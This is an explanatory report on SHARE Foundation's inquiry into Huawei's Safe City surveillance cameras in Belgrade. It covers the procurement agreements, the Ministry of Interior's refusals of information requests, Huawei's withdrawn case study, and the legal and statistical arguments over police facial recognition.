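# SHARE Foundation's investigation of the Huawei Safe City cameras in Belgrade

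## What did the Serbian police announce in 2019, and how had Huawei become their partner?

The Safe City cameras are a police surveillance network in Belgrade, the capital of Serbia. The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei supplies the equipment, and Serbia's Ministry of Interior (the Ministry), which runs the police, buys and operates it. "Safe City" is Huawei's name for a package of cameras, networks, storage, analysis software and command centres that it sells to police and city authorities in many countries. The Belgrade project became controversial in early 2019, when the minister and the police director said that the new cameras would recognise faces.

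Much of what the public knows about the project comes from SHARE Foundation (SHARE), a Serbian non-profit founded in 2012 that works on privacy, free expression and other rights online. The dispute also involves the Commissioner for Information of Public Importance and Personal Data Protection (the Commissioner), an independent official who oversees access to state documents and the protection of personal data. According to SHARE's *Living under the watchful eye*, the post was vacant at the time of the announcement because Rodoljub Šabić's second and final term had ended in December 2018.

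### The announcement

On 30 January 2019 the interior minister, Nebojša Stefanović, told the Fonet news agency that Belgrade would get 1,000 new cameras at 800 locations within two years, with software to recognise faces and licence plates. Patrol cars and officers on the street would gradually carry such cameras too, and the network would later spread to motorways and regional roads. On 9 February the police director, Vladimir Rebić, appeared on the state broadcaster, Radio-Television of Serbia. According to SHARE Foundation's *New surveillance cameras in Belgrade*, he said the work on face recognition was "in its final stage" and the police had already chosen the sites for the fixed cameras, after a broad analysis of crime in the city.

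BFPE, a Belgrade think tank, pointed out that Stefanović did not name the supplier. It inferred that the supplier was Huawei from contracts that Serbia had already signed. BFPE's chronology *How did Serbia and Huawei cooperate* records that Stefanović had already announced a pilot phase of "Safe City" in December 2017 and said that its cameras would include facial recognition software. The project's scale changed in January 2019 and again in July, when Stefanović spoke of 2,000 cameras, according to *Analiza Procene uticaja obrade na zaštitu podataka o ličnosti* (2019), a study of the project by the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy (BCSP), another think tank.

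### What a Safe City system does

Huawei described its offer to Serbia in a case study on its own website, "Huawei Safe City Solution: Safeguards Serbia", which it removed in March 2019. A user of the Beobuild forum had copied the text into a thread called *Kamere* ("Cameras"). The package has five parts:

- intelligent video surveillance, meaning cameras together with software that analyses their pictures;
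- intelligent transportation systems, which monitor traffic and vehicles;
- eLTE, a 4G radio network for the police that can carry video as well as voice;
- unified data centres, which store the recordings and the results of the analysis;
- command centres, where officers watch the pictures and send out patrols.

Huawei put the number of cities with such systems at 230, for more than 90 national or regional governments.

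Facial recognition is one function of the analysis software. The software first looks for faces in the video from a camera. This step, called face detection, doesn't identify anyone. The software then converts each face into a template, a series of numbers that describes its features, and compares the template with others in a database. Each comparison produces a similarity score, which should be higher for two pictures of the same person than for pictures of different people. When the score passes a threshold that the operator has set, the system reports a possible match. A lower threshold finds more of the people the police want but also flags more people they are not looking for.

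Even a small error rate can produce many false alerts when a camera scans a crowd. Suppose that 100,000 people pass in a day, ten of them are on a police list, and the software wrongly flags one stranger in a thousand. It would produce about 100 false alerts and at most ten correct ones, so about nine in ten alerts would be wrong. SHARE Foundation cites the British campaign group Big Brother Watch, which found in 2018 that on average 95% of the matches from British police systems had wrongly identified innocent people. That figure is a share of alerts, not of passers-by, and no comparable figure exists for Belgrade.

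The police can use the technology in two ways. In live identification, the system immediately compares every passing face with a list of wanted people and alerts an officer when it finds a match. In a search of stored video, an investigator uses the system after the event, either to identify an unknown person from a picture or to trace a known person's movements through the recordings. Stefanović's best-known remark about the cameras fits the second use better. RFE/RL (Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty) reported his promise that, in the area around Republic Square in central Belgrade, the police would know which street and which car a suspect had come from, and who had sat in that car before.

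BCSP (2023) describes one Huawei unit, the VCN3020, that shows the camera footage in the control centre in real time and can replay it. A storage system, OceanStor, keeps the results. Another unit, the VCM5020, does further analysis where the police need it, including facial recognition and behaviour analysis, to identify a person in a recording. According to Huawei's case study, the system can keep analysis results for one year.

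The system can name a person only if the database holds a name for their face. Emerging Europe's *Privacy advocates sound alarm as thousands of Chinese facial recognition cameras* reported how the Ministry later planned to solve that. The cameras would detect the face of everyone in range and save it as images and short clips, whether or not the police ever looked up a name. Recognition software would then identify people where there were grounds to suspect an offence, and it could also identify victims and witnesses. The police would compare the faces with their biometric database of identity documents, which has photographs of nearly all citizens aged 16 and over.

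A camera can therefore be capable of facial recognition without the function being switched on. The camera only has to deliver sharp enough pictures. To use the function, the police also need recognition software, a licence for it, a set of reference faces and a decision to run the comparison, all of which they can add later without replacing the camera. This explains part of the confusion in official statements. Rebić described the function as almost ready in February 2019, but Milosav Miličković, a state secretary at the Ministry, later said that the Ministry neither used nor possessed software for biometric facial recognition. Huawei's case study lists facial recognition among the functions that its test network in Belgrade "successfully verified", but leaves it out of the list of analysis software functions for the first phase proper. Because that list ends with "and others", the omission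 is only weak evidence that the first phase lacked facial recognition.

### The agreements with Huawei

The Ministry described the partnership in March 2019, in reply to SHARE's freedom of information requests. It traced the project back to 2009, when the Serbian and Chinese governments reached a general agreement in Beijing on economic and technical cooperation over infrastructure. The Ministry cited this agreement as the legal framework for its later work with Huawei. The two countries' police ministries also reached their own cooperation agreement that year, according to Kowalski (2021), in *What's Next for Huawei's Safe City Project in Belgrade?*, a policy brief from the University of Łódź.

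The Ministry and Huawei began talks in 2011 on improving the Ministry's information and telecommunications system in ways that would raise the general security of citizens. The Ministry called the project "Safe Society". On 17 December 2014, the two sides signed a Memorandum of Understanding on the next steps for carrying it out.

The most important document is the 2017 Strategic Partnership Agreement, under which the Ministry was to introduce eLTE technology and "safe city" solutions into its public security systems. According to BCSP, the government had given its consent in 2016. Djordjevic writes in *Public Recording with Secret Cameras* that this consent allowed the Ministry to meet its obligations under the agreement with money from the state budget, through a capital project (a budgeted public investment) called "Video surveillance in traffic – phase II".

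Sources disagree on when the parties signed the 2017 agreement. BFPE dates it to 3 February, and Huawei's case study to February. Kowalski places the Safe City project under an agreement of May 2017 that made Huawei a "strategic partner". February is almost certainly right for the police agreement, and the May document was a different one with a similar name. Serbia's education minister signed a strategic partnership with Huawei in Beijing on 14 May 2017. SeeNews' *China's Huawei to start offering Smart City solution in Serbia* reported the next day that it covered information and communication infrastructure in schools and other educational institutions. Huawei also presented its plans for a "Smart City" product in Serbia at that meeting, which probably helped later writers confuse the two agreements.

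On 17 September 2018, before the public announcement, the finance minister, Siniša Mali, signed a further contract with Huawei for the equipment, construction and services of the traffic surveillance project. SeeNews' *Huawei to install transport video surveillance system in Serbia* described it as one of five investment contracts from a visit to China by a delegation led by President Aleksandar Vučić.

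The capital project covered more than traffic, despite its name. According to BCSP's summary of the Ministry's September 2019 description, the planned functions for the first phase, at 61 locations, included reading licence plates, counting people, detecting objects left behind, and searching recordings by colour, place or direction of movement. The second phase would add cameras at more than 800 new locations over three years, automatic face recognition, and a link to digital maps to trace a vehicle's path. Police stations in the city's municipalities would also get access to the system. The January 2019 announcement was in all likelihood about this second phase, since Stefanović gave Fonet the same number of locations. Serbia had signed the purchase for this phase four months before the announcement.

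### The Countryman case

Huawei and several later reports trace the partnership to a fatal hit-and-run in Belgrade. One summer night, a driver hit Luka Jovanović, aged 21, on Branko's Bridge. Jovanović died after two days in a coma. The suspect fled to China through Turkey and Hong Kong. Serbian police sent photographs to their Chinese colleagues, who arrested him within three days. In its case study, Huawei leaves out the names and says that the arrest "inspired" the Serbian authorities, who were still using analogue cameras.

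The case study dates the accident to 2015 and calls the victim a child. Both details are wrong if it means the Countryman case, as RFE/RL and SHARE assume. Global Voices' *Hundreds Join a Grieving Father's Silent Protest of Slow Hit-and-Run Investigation* (2014) appeared on 14 August 2014, and by then the victim's father had been standing on the bridge every afternoon since 3 August. The year matters because an accident in 2015 could not have led to the memorandum of December 2014. Clarke and Shehadi (2022) write in *China's surveillance tech spreads in Serbian cities* that Vučić, then prime minister, and Stefanović signed the memorandum quickly because the arrest had so impressed them.

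Even with the right date, the case cannot explain how the partnership began, because the Ministry had been talking to Huawei since 2011, but it may well have sped up the partnership. The police were also under pressure at home over their old equipment. During the search for the driver, police officials said that some cameras in Belgrade were unusable and outdated. Damir Okanović, head of the Committee for Traffic Safety, responded that eight million euros had gone into a video surveillance fund over five years, but no cameras had been bought.

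The role of facial recognition in the arrest is less clear. Huawei's text credits only "new technologies" in an unnamed Chinese city. RFE/RL credits surveillance technology that includes facial recognition, while Clarke and Shehadi refer to biometric cameras that Huawei had developed. None of them describes how the Chinese police found the man.

### The reasons the authorities gave

Stefanović presented the cameras as a way to make citizens safer and fight crime. The Ministry has also said it needs the technology to track criminals and terrorists. By 2021, officials were describing a more modest purpose. They said the cameras controlled traffic and helped against crime "in the usual ways", and that no facial recognition software was active (Euronews, 2021).

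Huawei's case study supports its argument with figures it attributes to a Ministry publication. More than 49% of criminal cases in 2017 remained unsolved, and the country had 34,000 traffic accidents that year. Old cameras at sports grounds sent their pictures to a single room on the site, so commanders elsewhere could not follow a high-risk match. This is a good reason for better cameras and a better network, but not for facial recognition. The crime figures do not show that facial recognition would solve more cases. Andrej Petrovski, SHARE's head of technology, told Euronews that Belgrade was too safe to justify such an intrusive system. SHARE's director, Danilo Krivokapić, accepted in Emerging Europe that the cameras could reduce petty crime, but said that studies had found them much less effective against violent crime, organised crime and terrorism.

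Huawei has said little in public about Belgrade since it took down the case study. In 2019 the Associated Press reported, in a story ANSA also carried, that protesters feared the police would use the cameras to identify them, and that the police denied abusing the system. Huawei responded that it "complies with all applicable laws and regulations" in Serbia and wherever else it does business. That statement covers the company's own conduct, but not whether the police may lawfully use what they bought, which came to depend on Serbia's new Law on Personal Data Protection. According to RFE/RL, Huawei generally holds that the end user, which in Belgrade is the Ministry, is ultimately responsible for how the technology is used.

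## How did SHARE find out what the Ministry would not disclose?

SHARE began by sending the Ministry two requests under Serbia's Law on Free Access to Information of Public Importance. The first, dated 1 February 2019, followed up on Stefanović's statement to Fonet two days earlier. The second, dated 12 February, followed up on what Rebić had said on television three days earlier.

SHARE also had a political reason to ask quickly. Anti-government protests had spread across Serbia since December 2018, and SHARE feared that the authorities could pressure protesters and their families using biometric data, such as face templates, which can identify people by their body or behaviour.

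### The Ministry's answers

The Ministry answered on 7 March, 34 days after the first request and 23 days after the second. It sent a formal decision rejecting a request and a separate letter of reply. SHARE had asked for four main things, and the Ministry gave three different grounds for not supplying them:

- For the procurement papers, the Ministry said that all documents on the purchase of the video equipment were "confidential".
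- For the camera locations, it said that no document or other medium contained the information.
- For the crime analysis that Rebić had mentioned on television, it gave the same answer: no document contained it.
- For the impact assessment, which a body must make before it starts processing personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk, it said that the new Law on Personal Data Protection did not apply yet. Until then, a separate law on police records governed the recordings.

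An authority that refuses a request on grounds of secrecy concedes that the documents exist. The requester can then argue that the authority classified them wrongly, that the public interest outweighs the secrecy, or that the authority could release part of the text. "Confidential" (*poverljivo*) is the second lowest of four secrecy grades in Serbian law. The Ministry has justified the secrecy on grounds of national security, according to RFE/RL.

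When an authority says it has no document, there is nothing to declassify. The law gives access to information contained in documents and does not oblige officials to write down what they know. A requester who doubts the authority's answer has to show that the document exists.

This answer contradicted Rebić's claim that the police had already chosen the sites after a broad analysis of crime. If no document contained either the sites or the analysis, then the police had planned the network without writing the plan down, Rebić had exaggerated, or the Ministry's answer was wrong. The first explanation is hard to believe for a network of 800 locations, because a contractor needs addresses before it can install anything.

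BCSP reports that in September 2019 the Ministry was still drafting an instruction requiring its technical department to keep a register of all police camera systems, including their locations. This counts in the Ministry's favour, because it suggests there may have been no single list in March, although the information could still have existed in separate papers.

SHARE later overstated the Ministry's answer about the crime analysis. SHARE's *Huawei knows everything about cameras in Belgrade* (2019) says the Ministry stated that the analysis "actually didn't exist", but the Ministry had said only that no document contained it. SHARE's first article on the requests also used the word "confidential" in its heading about camera locations, although the Ministry had cited confidentiality for the procurement papers.

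The Ministry's answer on the impact assessment was correct about the date, since the new law applied only from 21 August 2019. The answer left unclear whether the Ministry had examined the privacy risks on its own initiative. The Ministry wrote an assessment in September 2019, and civil society groups obtained a copy from the Commissioner.

### The missing appeal and the second round of requests

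SHARE's 2019 accounts of the case mention no appeal against these answers. An appeal would have gone to the Commissioner, but Serbia had not yet filled that post. *Monitoring digitalnih prava u Srbiji* (2019), SHARE's review of digital rights from November 2018 to March 2019, noted the vacancy. The post was still empty around the end of June, when SHARE wrote a chapter on the cameras for an international yearbook. This would help explain why SHARE took the matter to the public, but SHARE has not given it as its reason.

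The Ministry's letter of 7 March had described the partnership with Huawei and named the main agreements, so civil society groups knew which documents to request. They then asked the Ministry for the 2014 memorandum, the 2017 agreement and several documents that it had signed with China's Ministry of Public Security.

The Ministry refused again. According to BCSP, it said the requests lacked "precise descriptions" of the information sought. That reason is hard to accept for agreements whose titles and parties the Ministry itself had supplied. SHARE Foundation said in its yearbook chapter that it would approach the Ministry again after the new data protection law began to apply.

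### What Huawei had published

By then SHARE had found a fuller description of the project in Huawei's public case study. SHARE published a summary on 29 March 2019.

According to SHARE Foundation, Huawei said it had started with nine test cameras at five sites, including the Ministry's headquarters, a sports arena, a commercial centre and a police station. The test came before the 2017 agreement. Huawei reported success with video retrieval, video compression, licence plate recognition, behaviour analysis, facial recognition and the diagnosis of picture quality.

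SHARE's English summary places these functions in "the first phase", which could suggest that the whole early network of about a hundred cameras had recognised faces. BCSP places them in the test, which had only nine cameras.

For the first phase, Huawei reported 100 high-definition cameras at more than 60 key locations and a remodelled command and data centre in Belgrade. The equipment included infrared licence plate recognition, 4K video and what Huawei called a virtual checkpoint system. Huawei said the police had solved many criminal cases with the system and could now find suspects in stored video. It said the Ministry would next extend the system to all of Belgrade, with the whole of Serbia as the final goal.

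These cameras were installed before the public debate about them began. The digits in SHARE's link to the case study appear to give the date 23 August 2018, and RFE/RL also puts its publication five months before Stefanović's remarks on the cameras in 2019. Huawei wrote that the first phase had been in place for more than five months by then. If these dates are right, about a hundred cameras were in place by March 2018, ten months before the minister announced a thousand more.

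The case study did not fill all the gaps the Ministry had left. SHARE's summary gives numbers, functions and plans, but no contract, price, list of addresses, crime analysis or impact assessment. Three months later Saša Djordjevic, a researcher at BCSP, told SHARE Foundation that people outside the project still did not know which equipment the Ministry was buying, what it cost, where it was or how the police would protect the data.

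Huawei's role was also already public. BCSP cites a story from 11 September 2017 by the broadcaster N1, headlined "Ministry of Interior acquires Huawei cameras and software", in which Stefanović argued that video surveillance greatly reduces crime. From then on the public could know who the supplier was, but not how far the work had gone. SHARE's article asked why citizens had no information about the cooperation in the initial phase, which is a fair question about the test and the terms of the deal.

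### The three accounts compared

The table lists what officials said publicly, what the Ministry wrote on 7 March 2019 and what Huawei published, as SHARE and BCSP report them.

| Subject | Officials in public | The Ministry in writing | Huawei's case study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cameras | 1,000 new cameras within two years | Procurement papers "confidential" | 100 cameras already installed |
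| Locations | 800 locations; sites for fixed cameras already chosen | Not contained in any document | More than 60 key locations already equipped |
| Crime analysis behind the locations | A broad analysis, already complete | Not contained in any document | None in SHARE's summary |
| Facial recognition | "In its final stage" | No information given | Tested successfully |
| Origin of the partnership | Not explained in the 2019 announcements | Talks since 2011, memorandum in 2014, agreement in 2017 | Followed the arrest in the Countryman case; agreement in 2017 |
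| Privacy and storage | Citizens need not worry about their privacy | New data protection law not yet applied; police records law governs | Data kept for up to a year |
| Planned extent | Belgrade, then motorways and regional roads | No information given | All of Belgrade, then all of Serbia |

SHARE's statement that the case study "largely contradicts" the information from the Ministry is only partly right. Huawei and the Ministry disagree about how the partnership began. But the Ministry had refused to describe the cameras and had not denied that they existed. The officials' figure of a thousand cameras and Huawei's figure of a hundred can also both be correct, because they most likely refer to different phases of the project.

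The clearest conflict is between what the Ministry's police director said on television and what its information officer wrote a month later. Bojan Perkov, a policy researcher at SHARE, told the technology site ZDNet that the written replies were "practically the opposite" of what the highest officials had said in the media. Biometric Update's *Serbia and Uruguay deploy Chinese biometric and surveillance technology amid growing controversy* reported his comments in April 2019.

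### Which of Huawei's claims have other support

Huawei wrote the case study as marketing, to sell the same package to other police forces, so it had a reason to present the Belgrade project as larger, smoother and more effective than it was. Readers can compare some of the case study's claims with the impact assessment that the Ministry wrote for the Commissioner in September 2019.

The Ministry's count supports Huawei's figures for the number of cameras. According to BCSP, the Ministry counted 59 movable and 47 fixed cameras at 61 locations in the first phase, and the total of 106 is very close to Huawei's figures. SHARE helped write the BCSP analysis, as Statewatch's *Serbia* notes, but the count came from the Ministry and was not made for sales purposes.

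In March, the Ministry had said that no document contained the locations. Six months later it could state exactly how many sites the first phase had, which makes the March reply harder to believe. The Ministry may have read SHARE's requests as covering only the new cameras that officials had announced, in which case its reply was narrower than it looked but not necessarily false.

The Ministry also confirmed that the command centre exists. It gave the address, in the Belgrade police building on Despot Stefan Boulevard, and said that officers could also watch live pictures at three police stations. Its answer does not show how much of the centre Huawei rebuilt.

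The one-year storage period that Huawei gave is plausible but less certain. Serbia's police law requires recordings that cannot be used in proceedings to be destroyed within a year, which matches Huawei's figure. The law on police records sets a minimum of 30 days and a maximum of five years for recordings that call for police action. BCSP could not tell from the impact assessment how long the Ministry kept the video or the results of the analysis.

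Huawei reported a successful facial recognition test, but no one has independently confirmed it. The report is consistent with the Ministry's plan to add facial recognition in the second phase. In the account that SHARE published, Huawei gave no error rate, number of people tested or description of the reference photographs, so "successful" could mean that the software recognized a few volunteers in good light.

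The claim about solved crimes is the weakest because Huawei gave no number of cases and no comparison with the period before the cameras, and neither SHARE nor BCSP cites police figures to support it. Huawei's last claim, about covering all of Serbia, goes beyond the motorways and regional roads that Stefanović had mentioned. This claim is evidence of what Huawei expected to sell, but only indirect evidence of what the Ministry had decided.

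SHARE also asked how a private company could access citizens' data. The case study, as SHARE summarised it, does not show that Huawei had such access. The Ministry later described a closed network with no internet connection, and said the system logs the activity of the Ministry's technical staff. BCSP's summary of this description leaves unclear whether Huawei's engineers can enter the system for maintenance. Huawei was still developing encryption for the system at the time.

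### The removal of the page

SHARE's article is dated 29 March 2019. At 9:29 the next morning, SHARE added a note that Huawei had removed the case study from its website "not long after" the article appeared, and linked to an archived copy. The case study had been online for about seven months.

SHARE had probably known of the page for at least a week. BCSP dates the archived copy to 22 March, and SHARE has said that it saved a copy because the content was sensitive. SHARE's earlier article on the Ministry's refusal, also dated 22 March on the group's website, links to the case study. The link is consistent with the archive date but is weak evidence by itself, because SHARE edited the article in February 2025 and SHARE's yearbook chapter dates the English version to 29 March.

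Huawei could have taken the page down on any day in seven months, but it did so just after SHARE published a critical article describing the page in detail. Huawei, or someone who had influence with the company, was probably reacting to the article or to the attention it drew.

It is not known who made the decision or why. Huawei has given no known explanation, and its 2019 statement on Serbia, which ANSA carried, did not address the missing page.

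In its 2019 chapter, SHARE wrote only that the case study had "strangely disappeared". Three years later, SHARE's Andrej Petrovski told RFE/RL that the removal showed the matter was "of big political concern for our government", which had not expected resistance from society.

Petrovski's interpretation assumes that the Serbian government played a part in the removal, but no published evidence shows that it did. The Ministry had a motive, because Huawei was advertising details of a project whose procurement papers the Ministry had classified. Huawei may also have had its own reasons, such as sparing a customer embarrassment or avoiding more bad publicity when the United States and some European countries were accusing it of espionage. The removal fits all of these explanations equally well. It also does not prove that the case study was accurate, because a company might withdraw a page that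 exaggerated its work as readily as one that revealed too much.

Huawei may not have completely withdrawn the story of the Belgrade arrest. In October 2019, the Associated Press still described the hit-and-run case as one Huawei advertised on its website, in a report CBS News ran as *Chinese facial recognition tech installed in nations vulnerable to abuse*. The reporters may have used the archived copy, or Huawei may have told the story on another page.

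The removal did little to keep the information from the public. In April, Biometric Update reported that the page was gone and that the archived copy described more than 100 cameras. In November, SHARE and its partners cited the same copy in their analysis of the Ministry's impact assessment.

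## Why did SHARE and the Commissioner say the system was unlawful?

SHARE and the Commissioner objected mainly to facial recognition and much less to ordinary cameras. The case against the system has four premises:

1. Software that identifies people in public places by their faces limits a right that the Constitution protects.
2. The state may limit such a right only through a law, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate.
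3. No Serbian law allowed the police to use facial recognition in this way.
4. The police had to assess the risks before starting. They had no assessment in early 2019, and the one they wrote that September was inadequate.

The Commissioner's findings concern the missing law and the assessment. SHARE and its partners also argued that the system was unnecessary and disproportionate.

### The right to privacy and its limits

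Ordinary street video contains personal data, but not always biometric data. Under Article 4 of the Law on Personal Data Protection, the image of a face becomes biometric data only through special technical processing that can uniquely identify the person. The police can do this processing live or later, on stored video. Ružić writes in *Tehnologija prepoznavanja lica i prava i slobode lica* (2024) that both count as biometric processing, although the risks differ considerably. The Ministry therefore could not avoid the rules by running the software only on recordings.

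Article 20 of the Constitution allows a law to limit a human right only for a purpose the Constitution permits, and only as far as that purpose requires in a democratic society. The limit must leave the substance of the right intact, and authorities must consider whether a smaller restriction would achieve the same purpose. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Serbia, sets a similar test for privacy. An interference must have a basis in law, serve a listed aim such as public safety, and be necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights interprets "necessary" as requiring a pressing social need.

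The Ministry disputed the first premise, arguing in its 2019 assessment that police recording in a public place does not violate anyone's rights because it is a legitimate police activity. BCSP and its partners replied that this contradicts the law, which requires an assessment when processing is likely to put rights at high risk. The Ministry's argument is also circular, since an assessment is supposed to help establish whether the activity is legitimate.

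European case law gives the Ministry little support. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, decided in July 2023, the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated a protester's rights to privacy and free expression by using facial recognition to identify and arrest him. Two older judgments on other kinds of data limited what authorities may do with the material they collect. In *Peck v. the United Kingdom*, the court found that a local authority had violated a man's privacy by releasing street camera footage of him without properly hiding his identity, though not by filming him. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, it ruled against the blanket retention of fingerprints and DNA from people whose cases had ended. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Biometrics in Belgrade*, a 2021 paper by SHARE staff, cites the two British cases.

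SHARE fears that people who expect the police to identify them may stay away from demonstrations, even if the police never use the software. Ružić considers this effect important but hard to measure, because people who censor themselves leave little evidence of it.

### The missing legal basis

Article 13 of the Law on Personal Data Protection allows the police to process data for law enforcement only if they need to do so for their work and a law provides for it. The law that provides for the processing must state at least its aims and purposes and the data to be processed. (Ružić cites this rule as Article 14.) Article 17 in principle prohibits processing biometric data. Under Article 18, an authority with legal permission to use such data must show that the use is necessary and apply safeguards.

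The Ministry relied on two other laws. In March 2019 it pointed SHARE to the police records law (the Law on Records and Data Processing in Internal Affairs). In its September assessment it cited Articles 13 and 47 of that law and Articles 11, 52 and 245 of the Law on Police.

Article 52 of the Law on Police lets officers monitor and record public places with video, audio and photographic equipment, in accordance with the police records law. That law defines video surveillance as an electronic system for watching and recording an area and sending the camera signal to a set location. This definition does not cover facial recognition.

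The Ministry's best argument comes from Article 13 of the records law, which separately mentions equipment for "recognition and identification of persons". The article also lists using biometric data to find offenders and missing people as one of the purposes of recordings. Article 47 includes biometric data among the contents of the Ministry's video records. Serbian police law therefore did mention biometric identification.

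BCSP and its partners gave two answers. The first is that Article 13 of the records law refers only to collecting video and audio recordings, so it does not cover face templates. This reading is narrow, because the police make templates from recordings and Article 47 expressly mentions biometric data. The second, stronger answer is that neither law specifies which biometric data the police may use, whose data they may use, or how and when they may collect it. The Law on Personal Data Protection requires a law to specify the data, and a general reference to "biometric data" hardly does so for a system that could scan everyone in a street.

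The Commissioner also found no legal basis for the system. Slobodan Nedeljković, a senior Ministry official, told a parliamentary hearing on 10 May 2021 that facial recognition was not in use, partly because of this finding.

The Law on Personal Data Protection does not fill the gap, because it has no specific rules on video surveillance, and neither did the previous law, from 2008. According to SHARE Foundation, which cites the Commissioner's annual report for 2018, the Ministry of Justice argued for leaving such rules out of the new law. The ministry said that a special law should regulate cameras and that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the model for the Serbian law, had no provisions on them.

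The GDPR's general rules cover cameras, although the Ministry of Justice was right that it has no separate chapter on them. In July 2019 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted guidelines on applying the GDPR to video devices. The general principles of the Serbian law likewise apply to the Belgrade cameras, as a SHARE staff member wrote on the discussion site about:intel in 2020. Serbia still had no special law on cameras in February 2022, when the Commissioner for Information of Public Importance and Personal Data Protection (2022) told a visiting member of the European Parliament that he favoured one.

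### When the duty to assess began

Article 54 did not yet bind the police when the Ministry replied to SHARE in March 2019, because Parliament had adopted the new law in November 2018 with a nine-month delay before it applied.

The reply did not settle whether facial recognition was lawful in the meantime. The Constitution, the European Convention and the 2008 data protection law applied throughout. Ružić writes that the police could not process biometric data under the 2008 law and the Law on Police. The Commissioner's office inspected the project in 2019, before the new law applied, and also found that facial recognition lacked a legal basis. It found that the technology was not in use and that no impact assessment existed under the new law.

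From 21 August 2019, the Ministry could no longer rely on the date. On 19 June, Deputy Commissioner Stanojla Mandić had signed *Odluka o listi vrsta radnji obrade podataka o ličnosti*, a decision listing the kinds of processing that require an assessment. The list includes large-scale use of biometric data to identify people and large-scale, systematic monitoring of publicly accessible areas. The second item covers a citywide camera network even without facial recognition.

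The duty applied at least to the planned cameras at 800 more locations and to facial recognition, which the police had not yet switched on. The Ministry could have argued that it did not apply retroactively to the hundred or so cameras already in place.

### The first assessment

The Ministry sent its assessment to the Commissioner on 23 September 2019, about a month after the duty began. SHARE, BCSP and Partners for Democratic Change Serbia (Partners Serbia), another civil society group, published a detailed analysis in November and a shorter policy brief in early December. They welcomed the Ministry's quick response and the first official details of the project, but concluded that the assessment met neither the formal nor the substantive requirements of the law.

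For police processing, Article 54 requires four elements. The table compares them with the Ministry's text, as BCSP and its partners describe it.

| Required element | What the Ministry wrote | What the three organisations found |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive description of the processing | A list of functions for each phase of the project | Unclear whether the assessment covered existing cameras, planned functions or both |
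| Assessment of risks to people's rights | One risk, the "human factor" | The weakest part; nothing on privacy, protest, free expression or discrimination |
| Measures against those risks | No measures tied to specific risks to rights | Missing, because the Ministry had not identified the main risks |
| Technical, organisational and staffing measures | A closed network, access logs, alarms and levels of access | The most detailed part, but incomplete |

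A reader could not learn from the Ministry's assessment when the police would use facial recognition, whose biometric data the software would need, who would receive the results, or whether anyone could verify a match. The assessment described intelligent surveillance several times, but only in technical terms and as a future plan. BCSP and its partners therefore argued that the Ministry had not yet assessed facial recognition at all.

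The "human factor" was nevertheless a real risk. In 2011, police camera footage of a couple having sex on a car near the Belgrade Arena appeared on the internet. The Ministry responded with rules that required personal smart cards, logs of each user's activity and internal cameras to watch the staff. In 2019 it was drafting further rules with five levels of access, from watching live pictures to defining searches and copying material. These measures address misuse by individual officers, but not the harm that facial recognition might do when officers use it as the Ministry intends.

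In an opinion that appeared by early December, the Commissioner also found that the assessment did not meet the legal requirements. According to Ružić, the Commissioner said the Ministry had not specified which camera systems it was assessing, their legal basis and purpose, or whether they covered Belgrade or all of Serbia. The Ministry had also confused sources of risk, such as human error, with the risks themselves, which are the effects those sources could have on people. The assessment did not describe such effects or estimate their likelihood and severity.

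The analysis by BCSP and its partners lists the legal provisions that the Ministry cited, but Ružić reports that the Commissioner found the Ministry had stated no legal basis. The Commissioner may have meant that the Ministry had not linked those provisions to particular systems and uses.

SHARE Foundation's *Unlawful video surveillance with face recognition in Belgrade* says the Commissioner confirmed the three organisations' findings. The Commissioner did confirm their main conclusion, that the assessment did not comply with the law. It is less certain that the Commissioner supported their arguments about the crime evidence and proportionality, because Ružić's summary of the opinion does not mention a ruling on either.

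### Crime, necessity and proportionality

In its assessment, the Ministry claimed, without citing a source, that British criminologists believe video surveillance can significantly help prevent crime. Fifteen pages later, it described the research as scarce, inconsistent and hard to compare. BCSP and its partners responded that researchers had carried out dozens of studies over forty years, and that the Ministry had used the evidence selectively.

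The studies they cite give a mixed picture:

- A British review from 2002, covering 22 locations, found less theft of and from cars but no effect on violent crime.
- A follow-up from 2009, covering 44 locations, found that crime in car parks fell by more than half, with no significant change in town centres, public housing or public transport.
- A 2017 review found about a quarter less crime in streets and underground stations, but no significant effect in car parks.
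- A 2019 review of 76 evaluations found reductions in property and drug crime but no significant reduction in violent crime.

This evidence contradicts the police director's claim that cameras "work wonders". It partly supports Stefanović's claim that cameras greatly reduce crime, from pickpocketing to serious offences. But the studies mostly compare crime before and after ordinary cameras were installed, so they show little about what facial recognition adds or how often recordings help to solve crimes. They weaken the Ministry's case but do not show that the technology would be useless to Belgrade's police.

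The Ministry also chose foreign examples from countries that rely heavily on cameras. BCSP and its partners cited bans on government use of facial recognition in San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville. Their survey also included cases where the technology was allowed, such as the Swedish data protection authority's decision to let the police use it. What Serbian law allows does not depend on any of these examples.

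On necessity, the Ministry gave no figures on whether crime in Serbia was rising, which offences were most common or how many of them cameras could prevent. It said it had chosen the new technology to follow recent developments and the example of other countries, which does not show that the system was necessary.

Proportionality also depends on the alternatives. BCSP and its partners asked whether the police could achieve the same aim without facial recognition, or with fewer cameras in places with proven security problems. The Ministry did not compare these options. The organisations called for a halt to the project and a broad public debate in their press release, *Serbia's MoI Should Suspend the Introduction of Smart Video Surveillance Systems*.

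The organisations also contrasted Belgrade with Cardiff, where the High Court of England and Wales had upheld police use of facial recognition in September 2019. The Welsh police had announced their deployments, limited them in time and used them for specific purposes, while the Belgrade plans had no such openness or time limits. Despite the Welsh safeguards, the Court of Appeal overturned the judgment in August 2020, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

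### How reliable is facial recognition?

SHARE also argued that facial recognition makes too many mistakes for police work. Its main evidence was Big Brother Watch's figure of 95% false matches, which is the share of alerts that were wrong, not the share of scanned faces that were misidentified.

If a system scans 200,000 people and produces 200 alerts, of which 190 are wrong, then 95% of the alerts are false. But the system has wrongly flagged only about one passer-by in 1,050, so the police could also truthfully say that it was correct for more than 99.9% of innocent people. If better software cut false alerts to a hundredth, the same crowd would produce about two, alongside the ten correct ones, and the false share would drop to about 17%.

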